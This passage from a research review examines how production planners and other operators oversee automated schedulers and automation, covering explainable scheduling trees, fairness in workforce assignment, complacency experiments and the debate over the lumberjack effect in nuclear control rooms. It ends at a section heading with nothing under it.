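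It is also unclear how far Adige uses the system. According to the article, the company has successfully implemented the solution, yet is still moving it into the production environment, with preliminary tests under way and quantitative indicators still to come.

The evidence from users comes mainly from individual meetings with five production experts. All five said the written descriptions helped them understand the trees more easily and quickly. One reported being able to follow the reasoning "without guessing". The researchers didn't report checking whether the experts understood the trees correctly, for example by giving them a new order and asking for its priority. People can find a text clear and still be misled by it. The disagreement between Phi-3 and the other models would have made a good test question.

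### Orders first, then workers

*Optimizing Fairness in Production Planning* (Nasuta, Cisi and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in the car industry that gives planners a different kind of influence. The plant makes parts such as doors and hoods on several production lines. Some parts demand much more physical effort than others, and there were concerns that the same workers kept getting the hard jobs. The software therefore has to decide both which line makes each batch and who works there. The researchers first tried to solve both problems together, but the solver often found no workable plan in a practical time, so they split the task into two layers.

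The first layer uses constraint programming. The developer states what must be true of a valid schedule, and a solver searches for one that meets all the conditions. Each batch must run on exactly one suitable line, no two batches may overlap on the same line, and priority batches must finish before any others start. Among the valid schedules, the solver looks for the lowest value of

*Z* = *w*₁ × makespan + *w*₂ × total lateness

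where the planner's choice of weights determines what counts. If both weights are 1, the solver will accept a minute of extra lateness on one batch in exchange for finishing the whole schedule more than a minute sooner.

The second layer treats staffing as a Markov decision process, a series of choices in which the next situation depends only on the present one and the choice made. The software divides the finished schedule into intervals at every shift change and whenever a batch starts or ends. It then fills the open positions one at a time. In the researchers' example, with three lines, two days and 43 workers, this takes 83 steps.

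A worker is eligible for a place only if she is on shift and medically cleared for that line and part. For eligible workers, the software uses three scores between 0 and 1. Experience reflects training on the task, and preference comes from a questionnaire. The third score, which the researchers call resilience, comes from wearable sensors that record signs of strain such as heart rate. A higher resilience score means the work is less demanding for that person.

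After the last assignment, the software adds a fairness score. It averages each worker's preference scores over all her assignments, and calculates

fairness = 1 − 4 × (variance of these averages).

If one worker averages 0.8 and another 0.4, the variance is 0.04 and fairness is 0.84, which sounds high for a plan that gives one of them much more of the work she likes. If both average 0.2, fairness is a perfect 1, because they dislike their work equally. A planner who sees only the final number could easily misread it.

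Nasuta and colleagues compared three ways to fill the places. A greedy method always takes the assignment with the highest immediate reward, reinforcement learning uses a policy trained in advance, and tree search tries out random continuations of the plan before each step. With all three human factors weighted equally, the average scores were close:

| Method | Experience | Preference | Resilience |
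|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Tree search | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.40 |

The greedy method is by far the easiest to explain, since it always picks the highest-scoring pairing of worker and line still open. It also performs almost as well as the other methods on these three measures. It should do worse on fairness, because it can't take the fairness score into account until the last assignment. But the researchers publish no fairness scores for the three methods, so their conclusion that the system improves fairness over baseline approaches is hard to check.

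The choice of weights affects the results more than the choice of method. When the greedy method considers only preference and fairness, average preference rises from 0.57 to 0.60 and average experience falls from 0.52 to 0.42. A line manager who wants to please the crew might not expect to lose that much experience for so small a gain in preference. Seeing both numbers together would let the manager reconsider.

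### What the experts criticised

Experts from the car industry tried the system on realistic planning weeks. They chose settings from menus, generated a schedule, scored it from 1 to 10 and then changed the settings for the same week. Nasuta and colleagues report 16 sessions with ten experts in one part of the paper and ten sessions covering 16 weeks in another. The average score was 8.03 for the schedules for orders and lines and 8.47 for the worker assignments.

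The paper presents these averages on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire about how easy a system is to use, and places them between "good" and "excellent". Since the experts were scoring individual schedules, it isn't clear how much the scores reflect ease of use and how much they reflect the quality of the plans. The experts also didn't score a human planner's plan for comparison.

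The experts' criticisms are more informative than their scores. Several noted that the software packed the schedule tightly and finished parts long before they were due, so the plant would have to store them. They also found idle gaps that seemed to serve no purpose. Both faults follow from the formula for *Z*, which penalises late parts but not early ones. In the researchers' small example, the solver could postpone one batch by up to 1,440 minutes, a full day, without changing *Z*, so its choice of start time within that range was arbitrary.

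The experts also objected that the schedule moved workers between lines mid-shift, which takes time that the model ignores. The software also assigned machine operators to set-up periods, when specialised staff change the tools. The researchers propose a remedy for each objection, such as penalising early completion or keeping workers on the same line.

The experts didn't have to understand constraint programming to find these faults, because they knew what a good week looks like in their plant and could see where the proposed one differed. But they couldn't remove the fault through the menus, which offered three settings for the first layer and twelve for the second. None of the 36 combinations makes early completion count against a plan, so somebody has to rewrite the objective.

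### What eleven planners asked for

Designers can also ask planners what they want before building anything. In *Assessing stakeholder perspectives on the explainability of AI solutions*, Heider, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) surveyed eleven production planners, the full team for the German sites of a large manufacturer. The planners used simple software whose schedules they had to correct every day, and a more capable optimiser was due to replace it. The survey's 31 questions covered repairing the schedule when a delivery fails to arrive and the daily planning of upcoming jobs.

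All eleven planners thought that AI could help them. But six would not trust a repaired schedule without additional information, and eight said the same about daily planning. For the repair task, no planner was willing to rely on the system merely because it had performed well before.

The planners mainly wanted to know about the result. Eight wanted the system to justify a schedule that breaks a constraint, such as a limit on overtime. Seven wanted to see the best three solutions when several were valid, and tables were the most popular format. Most also wanted a warning if the software had found its solution just before its time limit, since a longer search might find a better one.

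Eight planners asked for a detailed description of the algorithms, but nine wanted the information about the search to fit in a tooltip, the small box that appears when the mouse rests on an item. At least six must therefore have asked for both. They may want a full explanation once and a short one every day. Only four asked to see the developers' assumptions alongside a solution, although wrong assumptions are a common reason planners have to overrule a schedule.

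The eleven people surveyed make up the whole team, but at only one company, and Heider and colleagues warn that the results don't necessarily apply elsewhere. The planners were also describing what they would want from software they had not yet used, with researchers from the university and the company in the room. A planner who asks for three alternatives on a questionnaire may stop looking at the second and third after a month. The survey is useful for deciding which designs to test first, but it can't show that any of them leads to better decisions.

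### Explaining a neural scheduler afterwards

A planner can read a decision tree directly, because the rules in the tree are the rules the software applies. A neural network's decisions come from thousands of numerical weights rather than readable rules, so researchers use a second method to explain its output afterwards.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to explain the decisions of a neural scheduler, in this case one for a flow production line. One of its two methods belongs to the SHAP family, which divides the difference between a particular output and the average output among the inputs. Suppose the network gives jobs an average score of 5 and gives this job an 8. The explanation might attribute +2 to the due date, +1.5 to the matching tool and −0.5 to the long processing time,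 which add up to the difference of 3.

The planner can learn from such an explanation which inputs mattered, but not what the network would do if the due date moved by two days. She can find that out in the illustrative tree by following another branch. SHAP also usually treats the inputs as independent to simplify the calculation, so its numbers may depend partly on jobs that could never exist, such as one due before its material arrives.

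Fischer and colleagues found that explanation methods of this kind are hard to prove wrong and seldom take account of what the audience knows. They propose first writing down hypotheses in the plant's own terms, for example that the scheduler prefers jobs that need no tool change. The analyst derives these hypotheses from expert knowledge, the training reward and the production data, then checks whether the explanations agree with them. A confirmed hypothesis can serve as an explanation for planners, though the analyst has to repeat the check when conditions change.

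Later researchers have doubted that planners could use the raw numbers. Based on limited pilot tests, Heider and colleagues expect that their planners would need extensive training to benefit from methods such as SHAP, and there is no time or budget for it. Genetti and colleagues cite the neural study as an example of explanation after the fact and chose trees instead. Their language-model descriptions are also explanations after the fact, and one of the four was probably wrong, but with a tree, people can check the description against it.

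The choice still depends on the problem. Adige's trees use only five facts about each order, and the company has weeks to build a machine. Genetti and colleagues acknowledge that the method would be harder to use in a plant that reschedules every hour. A neural scheduler, once trained, can respond almost at once.

### Understanding the rules without foreseeing the schedule

Readable rules do not guarantee control, because a schedule results from many applications of the rules, and these affect one another. Suppose two assembly teams follow a single rule: when a team is free, it starts the most urgent order whose parts have arrived. Team 1 begins with order X, which takes two days, and team 2 begins with order Y, which takes three. Two orders remain. S is urgent and takes two days. L is less urgent and takes six, and its parts have already arrived.

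| | Parts for S arrive on day 3 | Parts for S arrive on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | X until day 2, then L until day 8 | X until day 2, then S until day 4 |
| Team 2 | Y until day 3, then S until day 5 | Y until day 3, then L until day 9 |
| Everything finished | Day 8 | Day 9 |

When the supplier delivers a day earlier, the plant finishes a day later. Anyone can understand the rule, and both teams followed it correctly, but few people would predict this outcome without working through the schedule. Nobody can do that in their head for twenty assembly areas and several hundred orders.

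Adige's scheduler can surprise planners in other ways. In the illustrative tree, an m1 order due on day 45 has priority 10 if its c1 arrives on day 9 but priority 3 if it arrives on day 10, so a one-day delay moves it from the top of the queue to near the bottom. Many orders also share a priority, and the software ranks these by drawing random numbers within the range for that priority. A tree with five end points would put an average of 69 of the 345 real orders at each one, and a planner can't tell from the tree which of the 69 comes first.

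The software evolves a new tree whenever it reschedules, so what a planner learns about one tree may not help her with the next. Genetti and colleagues acknowledge that chance in the search can lead to very different trees. They expect planners' votes to make the results more stable, but they haven't yet shown this.

The planner can foresee the schedule only by running it in the twin. In the two-team example, a simulation would show her that everything finishes on day 9. She could then try giving L priority over S, which would finish everything on day 8 but delay S from day 4 to day 5. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the two customers. If all m1 machines wait too long, she can use the tree to find the branch responsible. She then needs a way to change that branch, or at least the priority of one order, but a vote between two trees doesn't let her do either.

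None of these studies measured how well planners can do this. In a simple test, one group would get only the schedule, a second would get the schedule and the tree, and a third would get the schedule, the tree and the simulator. Each planner would predict the finishing dates of ten orders after a late delivery and then try to repair the schedule. Some of the proposed schedules should contain a planted mistake, because an explanation that makes planners more confident doesn't necessarily help them notice when the software is wrong.

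## Laboratory experiments on complacency and lost awareness

A planner can find a mistake in a schedule only if she looks for it. In the early 1990s, psychologists began to measure how many failures people miss while automation does part of the work and how slowly they decide after it stops, two parts of the problem that Bainbridge had described. The participants did simulated flight and navigation tasks, not production planning.

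### Four gauges and a joystick

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 participants in all and presented what they called the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes what appears to be the first experiment in more detail.

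In that experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at once on a small computer screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and supervised four gauges. The first two tasks were always manual, while the computer handled the gauges. When a pointer moved away from its normal position, a red light usually came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed a fault, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

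Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The researchers varied how many of them the computer missed.

| Condition | Faults the computer missed per block | Total over the first ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability (87.5%) | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low reliability (56.25%) | 7 | 70 |
| Variable reliability | 2 and 7 in alternate blocks | 45 |

The researchers told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges. They also warned that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

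In the first block, the constant and variable groups did not differ significantly. In every later block, the variable group caught more of the faults that the automation missed. Its detection rate rose above 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's rate stayed low. For the last two blocks, the researchers switched off the automatic monitoring. The constant group then improved, but it did not catch up with the variable group in those twenty minutes. Both groups had detected a similarly high share of faults when they did all three tasks by hand, so the constant group was able to detect the faults.

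When the computer's reliability was constant, people did about as badly whether it missed two faults per block or seven. The difference was not significant, even though they had to step in 20 times in the first case and 70 times in the second.

The 1993 paper reports that participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, and that the pattern of reliability then no longer mattered. The problem therefore seems to require both competing work and automation whose reliability stays constant.

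Even in the high-reliability condition, the monitoring system missed one fault in eight, which a factory would not accept. Participants faced a missed fault every five minutes on average, whereas a planner may go weeks without seeing the scheduler make a serious mistake. The researchers suggested that complacency could also limit performance at 99% reliability or more, but they did not test this.

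### Slower decisions after an expert system fails

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) had participants make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, software that applies specialists' rules to a problem. The expert system then failed, and the researchers measured how long participants took to decide without it.

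After the expert system failed, people made decisions more slowly, and this slowing was associated with low situation awareness. The amount of control they had kept while the system worked was a major factor in how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

Researchers commonly measure awareness by stopping a simulation without warning, hiding the screens and asking participants questions. Separate questions can test what people have noticed, what they understand and what they expect to happen next. Someone who has only read the alarm list might know which machine has stopped but not which department will run out of work first.

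Kaber and Endsley later described how much control a person keeps by separating four activities: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Gawron (2019), in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, a review for the American research organisation MITRE, reproduces their ten levels of automation. In "decision support", the person and the computer both generate options and the person selects one. In a "rigid system", only the computer generates options, and the person still selects. A planner choosing a schedule makes the final decision in both cases, but in the rigid system she never has to work out a schedule herself. If passive processing causes the loss of awareness, she should understand the plant less well with the rigid system.

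Endsley and Kaber studied levels of automation in a simulated control task in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). The National Academies committee that reviewed this research found that intermediate levels, which had seemed a way to keep operators involved, improve awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. The committee expects the least harm from AI that helps people understand a situation, and the most harm from AI that handles a whole function from gathering data to acting.

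The link between low awareness and slow decisions doesn't prove that one caused the other. A person who has kept more control has also practised deciding more recently, and that alone might make her faster when the software fails.

### Attention, understanding and skill

Three mechanisms could explain why people perform badly when automation fails. They require different remedies, and neither of the two classic experiments tests all three.

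The simplest explanation is that attention moves to other tasks. The gauge experiments tested this directly, and the effect disappeared when people had no other tasks. Pilots' incident reports also support this explanation. Gawron describes Jones and Endsley's analysis of 143 incidents, in which failure to monitor was the main awareness problem and distraction by another task was its most frequent cause. The National Academies committee notes that companies often automate a task so that people can do something else. A planner who spends the morning phoning suppliers while the scheduler runs is using the software as intended.

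But competing tasks can't explain why the variable group did so well, since it had the same joystick and fuel tanks to manage. Parasuraman and his co-authors proposed that people form a fixed view of a machine when they first use it, and that routine then reinforces this view. A machine whose reliability changes every ten minutes would keep them from forming a fixed view. This fits the results, but the experiment measured whether participants caught faults, not what they thought of the computer.

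In a study that Gawron describes, Prinzel and colleagues gave 40 students a questionnaire that measures potential for complacency. High scorers were worse at monitoring the automated system. They were also worse at the manual tracking task, which is odd if complacency means neglecting the automated task in favour of the manual ones. High scorers were also more prone to boredom and to everyday lapses such as overlooking road signs, so the questionnaire may partly measure general inattention.

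The second mechanism is that people understand a process less well when they watch it than when they act on it. A planner who has to move the pump housings herself discovers that they don't fit on any other machine. If she only approves the software's solution, she may never learn this, even if she reads every line. Endsley and Kiris tested this mechanism most directly. The gauge experiments barely test it, because a participant can notice a displaced pointer without understanding the process behind it.

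People lose skill more slowly than they become complacent or lose awareness. The participants who monitored the gauges practised the three tasks for only ten minutes and were then tested for two hours, which was too short a time to build up much skill, let alone lose it. An experiment on skill loss would have to let people become good at a job, automate the job for months and then take the automation away.

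A trainer can use an exercise to distinguish lack of awareness from lack of skill. The trainer stops the scheduling software, gives the planner a complete and current list of jobs, machines and stock, and lets her read it before starting the timer. If she then builds a good sequence quickly, her main problem in a real breakdown is not knowing the state of the plant. If she still struggles, she needs practice, and a better display won't help much.

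### When rare checks are sensible

In *Attention and Complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed faults are not enough to show complacency. A person who divides her attention optimally among several displays will still miss some events, and she should look less often at a display that seldom shows anything important. A researcher can call her complacent only after showing that she looked at a display less often than she should have.

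A missed fault was visible on the gauges for ten seconds, so a participant who glanced at them once every 30 seconds would catch about a third of the faults. To catch 80%, she would have to glance every 12.5 seconds, and each glance would take her eyes off the joystick target. The instructions were to concentrate on the manual tasks and also to supervise the computer, but they didn't specify how much tracking error was acceptable in exchange for detecting one more fault.

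Suppose a planner needs three minutes to compare the scheduler's data with the shop floor, and a fault she misses costs ten hours of rework, or 200 times as much. Checking pays if

chance of a fault since the last look × 200 > 1,

which means a chance above 0.5%. With one fault per 1,000 hours, the chance reaches 0.5% after about 5 hours. With one fault per 100 hours, it takes half an hour. A planner who looks at the more reliable system ten times less often is not being careless.

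This calculation assumes that faults arrive at a constant, known rate and never announce themselves, that a check always finds them, and that every check costs the same. It also treats the loss as all or nothing: a check now prevents the whole ten hours, and no check means she loses all of it. Often the damage grows with time, as when a wrong change-over time disturbs one job after another. Suppose each hour that a fault goes unnoticed costs as much as 40 checks. Checking every *T* hours costs 1/*T* per hour, and a fault goes unnoticed for *T*/2 hours on average. With *r* faults per hour, the total cost per hour is

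1/*T* + *r* × 40 × *T*/2,

which is lowest when *T* = √(2/(40*r*)).

| Fault rate | Fixed loss of 200 checks | Loss of 40 checks per unnoticed hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | Check every 5 hours | Check every 7.1 hours |
| 1 per 100 hours | Check every half hour | Check every 2.2 hours |

If the fault rate rises tenfold, the planner should check ten times as often under the first assumption but only about three times as often under the second. An observer who doesn't know how the losses arise can't tell whether checking every two hours is often enough.

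The fault rate is usually uncertain too. A scheduler that has run for 1,000 hours without a fault might still have a true rate of three faults per 1,000 hours, since at that rate it would have about a 5% chance of running that long without one. Under the fixed-loss assumption, a rate that high would justify a check every hour and 40 minutes. A planner would be wrong to conclude from the clean record that the system never fails, even though most of her shifts will pass without a fault.

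### Telling complacency from economy

To show complacency, a researcher has to measure how often people look, for example with an eye tracker, as well as how many faults they catch, because someone may look straight at a displaced pointer and fail to register it. More frequent checks would not solve that problem. The researcher also needs to set the costs and tell participants what they are, and can then calculate the best checking interval and compare it with the one participants actually use.

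*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, by Bagheri and Jamieson, takes this approach to a flight simulation with one automated task. Their model rates the efficiency of each way of dividing attention. The most efficient strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. When they applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, as the complacency account would predict. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with complacency, which should not lessen as people get used to the machine. The participants may instead have been learning where to look.

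Their result is also a problem for the other side, because if the best strategy doesn't depend on reliability, then sensibly saving effort can't explain why the constant and variable groups at the gauges performed so differently. At least one group must have been looking too often or too rarely. The low-reliability constant group's behavior is the hardest to defend, since its computer missed more faults than the variable group's did, yet its members caught a smaller share of those missed faults.

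The clearest test would be to change the fault rate during the work. Suppose a planner checks every five hours, which is right for one fault per 1,000 hours, and the plant then announces that a new fixture has made the planned change-over times much less reliable. If she starts checking every half hour, or at whatever interval the new fault rate justifies, she had been limiting her checks because faults were rare. If she has read the announcement and has the time but still checks every five hours, that is good evidence of complacency. A factory could run this test with its own software if the log records when planners open the comparison of planned and actual times.

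### Varying the reliability on purpose

The gauge experiments suggest the uncomfortable remedy of making the automation less consistent. This could even increase the number of faults caught. The variable computer caught 71.9% of the faults on average. If the person catches 80% of the rest, the two together catch about 94.4%. A computer with a steady 87.5% matches this only if the person catches 55% of what it misses, and people who watch a steady system may well catch less.

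No production manager would let a camera system miss more cracked castings just to keep the inspector alert, and the inspector would have more than twice as many missed faults to find. A plant could instead insert harmless test errors, such as an impossible change-over time in a proposed schedule, and have the software remove them before release. The plant could use these to measure how many mistakes the planner catches, which it otherwise learns only when real mistakes cause damage. But the test errors would also take up the planner's time, and the experiments don't show whether people who know about the tests get better at finding real errors or only test errors.

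### Handing the task back for a while

The Navy report's other experiment tested whether people can switch between manual and automatic work without harm, as Bainbridge's short manual period in every shift would require. It used the same three tasks and another 24 participants. Six worked without automation throughout. The other 18 did one task manually for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, and took it back for ten, going through this cycle four times. While the computer did one task, people generally did better at the others, though the benefit shrank with practice. Taking the task back caused no lasting loss of performance.

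The researchers had also built small deviations into the automated tasks, such as a slow drift of the target, to test how well participants supervised them. Participants reported 50% of the deviations in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and only 25% in fuel management, the most complex of the three tasks. Ten minutes of automation did little harm to their manual control, but they missed at least half of the deviations. The result for manual control does not show how well a planner would retain manual skill after a year without practice.

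The National Academies committee lists studies in which periods of manual work improved engagement, joint performance and skill retention. It also cites Kaber and Endsley, who found that the time people spend in manual control mainly affects their workload, while the degree of automation mainly affects their awareness. If that holds in a factory, a planner who builds the schedule by hand one day a week may keep her skill but still not know what the software is doing on the other days.

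Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, pooled 35 studies of automation that changes its level during operation. People handled failures better with this automation than with fixed automation or manual work, by about 0.30 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). This means the average person with changing automation does better than about 62% of the comparison group. The benefit for workload was larger, at about 0.50 standard deviations. Because the comparison group mixes fixed automation with manual work, these figures don't measure how much handing tasks back helps people who would otherwise only watch. The size of the effect is uncertain because the estimates are rounded and come from a single conference paper.

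Johnson found the largest benefits when the system changed the automation in response to the person's state, such as signs of overload, and the smallest and least consistent when it responded to poor performance. An operator who has made one small error may resent losing control because of it. People may also fail to take over when they don't expect the system to hand a task back. None of the 35 studies measured long-term skill retention, and only two tested manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between changing and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline.

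### Letting people see failures in training

Training could include failures, so that people don't learn to expect a perfect machine, but experiencing failures is not enough by itself. The constant low-reliability group performed poorly even though its computer missed 70 faults. Gawron describes experiments by Riley in which students could leave a simple classification task to an automatic aid. The share who used the aid did not fall after it failed. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, conclude from their review that simple practice does not overcome complacency.

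Much of this experience taught people very little, however. When a participant overlooked a fault that the computer had missed, the pointer returned to normal after ten seconds, with no sign that she had missed anything, so the less she checked the gauges, the more reliable the computer seemed. A trainer who replays the session and points out each missed fault gives her information that practice alone does not. For a planner, the equivalent would be to work through last month's schedules, some with real mistakes in them, and learn immediately afterwards which mistakes she had missed.

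Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic about automation bias, which they say neither training nor instructions can prevent. If an inspector sees a crack and still accepts the camera's result, training him to look more often may not change his decision.

### AI systems that get worse without a signal

In the gauge task, the computer's reliability changed on a fixed schedule, and anyone who looked could see its failures. Software that learns can deteriorate less visibly, for instance when the plant introduces products that were not in the software's training data. In a recent paper, Tan and colleagues consider systems that become less reliable without any explicit sign. Operators then have to infer the decline from a few scattered, partly random errors while they keep working.

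This is hard even for a careful planner. Suppose 1 in 100 of the scheduler's proposals contains an error, and an update raises this to 1 in 20. If the planner checks five proposals a day, she will have checked 60 after twelve working days, with a 95% chance of having seen at least one error. But one error is weak evidence that the scheduler has become worse, because the old version would produce at least one in 60 proposals 45% of the time. Three or more errors would be a clear sign, since the old version would produce that many only about 2% of the time. However, the worse version would do so only 58% of the time, so she would have a 42% chance of finishing the twelve days without a clear sign.

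If the planner checks rarely, she misses individual faults and also takes longer to find out that faults have become more common, so she goes on using a checking interval that is no longer right. The earlier calculation leaves out this delay. If she checked 20 proposals a day, she would have the same evidence after three days. The plant could give her evidence even sooner by testing each new version of the software on a few hundred old planning problems with known mistakes and telling her the result before she uses it.

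## Whether the laboratory results hold for professional operators

Most participants in experiments on automation failure have been students who had only just learned the task. A planner with fifteen years in the same plant might cope much better when her scheduling software fails. Researchers have debated since 2018 whether the laboratory results apply to people like her, and most of the debate concerns one experiment with nuclear control-room crews.

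### Eighteen experiments ranked by degree of automation

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey published a meta-analysis of earlier experiments. They searched for studies since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation, and found 18.

They ranked the systems within each experiment by degree of automation, starting with manual work at rank 0. It is unclear whether a system with thorough analysis and no advice should rank above one with little analysis and some advice, but none of the 18 experiments compared such systems.

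Few of the original papers reported how large the effects were, so the researchers also ranked the outcomes, based on which differences were statistically significant. For example, if people did significantly better with high automation than with low or middle, and those two didn't differ significantly, low and middle would share a rank. The researchers compared the ranking of automation levels with the ranking of outcomes using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 (opposite order) to +1 (same order) and would be 0.82 in this example. They then averaged tau across the experiments.

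| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with degree of automation | *p* (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

With more automation, routine work went better and people tended to find it less demanding, but they knew less about what was happening and did worse when they had to take over. Wickens calls this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

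The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm. The tests were one-sided, so they could detect effects only in the predicted direction. Ordinary two-sided tests would double the *p* values, to about 0.06 for performance after a breakdown and 0.10 for awareness. Results for awareness also varied between experiments. It fell with more automation in five, did not change significantly in four and rose in two. Tau also doesn't measure the size of an effect, so an aid that saves one second and an aid that saves a minute get the same value if the pattern of significant differences is the same.

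### From analysing to choosing

Six of the experiments compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps choose what to do. Across these six, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A program that lists the orders at risk when milling machine 3 fails is of the first, safer kind, while one that proposes a new sequence is of the second.

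The researchers explain that people stay more aware when they choose actions themselves, much as they better remember words they have produced themselves. They recommend that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a poor takeover would have serious consequences. They also reject the rule that a medium degree of automation is best, since each increase seems to bring some benefit and some risk.

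But the −0.90 has a narrow basis, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a breakdown (taus of −0.82 and −1.00). Both came from Manzey's group in Berlin and had student participants. The boundary is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found about passive processing, but two student experiments aren't enough to support a design rule for factories.

*Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) singles out the four experiments in the meta-analysis whose participants were not students, and finds little sign of the predicted pattern. Higher automation improved routine performance for airline pilots, worsened it for military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and made no significant difference in the other two studies. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured manual performance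 after a breakdown, and it found no significant effect. The meta-analysis therefore provides almost no evidence for or against an effect of automation on how well professionals take over. Its finding that expertise did not change the results rests on the same four studies.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology reanalysed a 2002 experiment with eight crews of three licensed operators. The crews worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear plant and its control room.

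The automation was a computerised version of the plant's operating procedures. Each crew carried out the procedures under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing amounts of automation. The researchers randomly assigned four variants of the scenario to these conditions.

In each variant, the crew first spent about half an hour testing the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One pilot valve failed, which left a relief valve stuck open. The automation could not continue because the conditions for its next step were not met, and the crew was expected to close a second valve, the block valve, instead. A disturbance such as a leak then triggered the relief system, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve again to keep the plant from cooling too fast and losing coolant. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically and the same problem returned.

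| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Response time | No significant effect |
| Task performance | No significant effect |
| Workload | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Higher |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of their own out-of-the-loop difficulties | Worse |

The lumberjack effect predicts lower workload, lower awareness and worse handling of failures. The objective measures showed none of these, and awareness rose. In their 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning report only a borderline overall difference in awareness (*p* = 0.05), but a clearer steady upward trend across the four conditions (*p* = 0.01). They concluded that designers of complex plants should not rely on the model.

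They also point to two other simulator studies. In an earlier experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, awareness or workload. This is weak support because, judging by the statistics, the experiment had only about six participants, and the slides describe them as licensed operators in a table but as mostly engineers on another slide. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing, but did not find the drops in performance they had expected.

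### Objections to the experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections in their 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Endsley later endorsed four of them and added her own. Jamieson and Skraaning kept their conclusions in their first answer, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), and answered again in 2024.

The objection to the awareness measure is convincing. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often these ratings matched those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues point out, an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley adds that by the end of the scenario a crew may have worked out what it had not understood when the fault occurred. The experimenters reply that the stuck valve kept coming back,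 so operators had to keep updating their understanding of it, and that stopping a realistic simulation to ask questions disturbs the work. These are good reasons for choosing the measure, but it still doesn't measure what operators knew at the critical moment. The rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence against the lumberjack effect, though it isn't evidence for the effect either. The meta-analysis was hardly stricter, since it counted some errors as signs of lost awareness.

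Eight crews are also very few. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. A smaller loss could easily go unnoticed. The experimenters therefore added data from two more scenarios, which gave a statistical power of 0.94, and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance (*p* = 0.78 and 0.70). Because power depends on the assumed effect size, this doesn't rule out a small loss, but it makes a large one less likely.

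Endsley was wrong to doubt the result for awareness on the grounds that the confidence intervals of the four conditions overlapped. When the same crews work in all conditions, such overlap is a poor guide to whether the conditions differ. Suppose three crews take 60, 120 and 180 seconds with little automation and 70, 130 and 190 seconds with more. Every crew is 10 seconds slower with more automation, but the intervals around the averages, 120 and 130, are wide and overlap because the crews differ so much.

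Her point about surprise is stronger, because crews could expect another stuck valve after the first. The experimenters report that crews still varied widely in whether and when they used the block valve, so the task evidently remained difficult. But a fault can be difficult even when crews expect it, and the classic concern is about the operator who has seen the automation work for months.

A more basic problem is that the experiment had no measure of routine performance. A trade-off has two sides, and the experiment could at best show that one of them was missing. It is also unclear which side it measured. In their 2018 table, Jamieson and Skraaning entered the result under task performance in routine work and left the column for manual performance after a breakdown empty, but the 2019 article presents the same experiment as a test of performance under failure.

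The operators' own ratings are the only results that clearly agree with the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning warn that operators might just have disliked automation they weren't used to. That is possible, and operators can feel out of the loop without responding more slowly. Still, the crews may have noticed a difficulty that they could compensate for in this scenario but not on a busier day.

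Endsley also cites 26 aviation accidents and incidents that Gawron had collected, and attributes 58% of them to loss of awareness or being out of the loop. This is good evidence that experienced professionals can have these problems too. It doesn't show that the risk grows with the degree of automation, because the list contains only flights on which something went wrong. Showing that would also require data on how many flights with more and with less automation ended safely.

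### What counts as an automation failure

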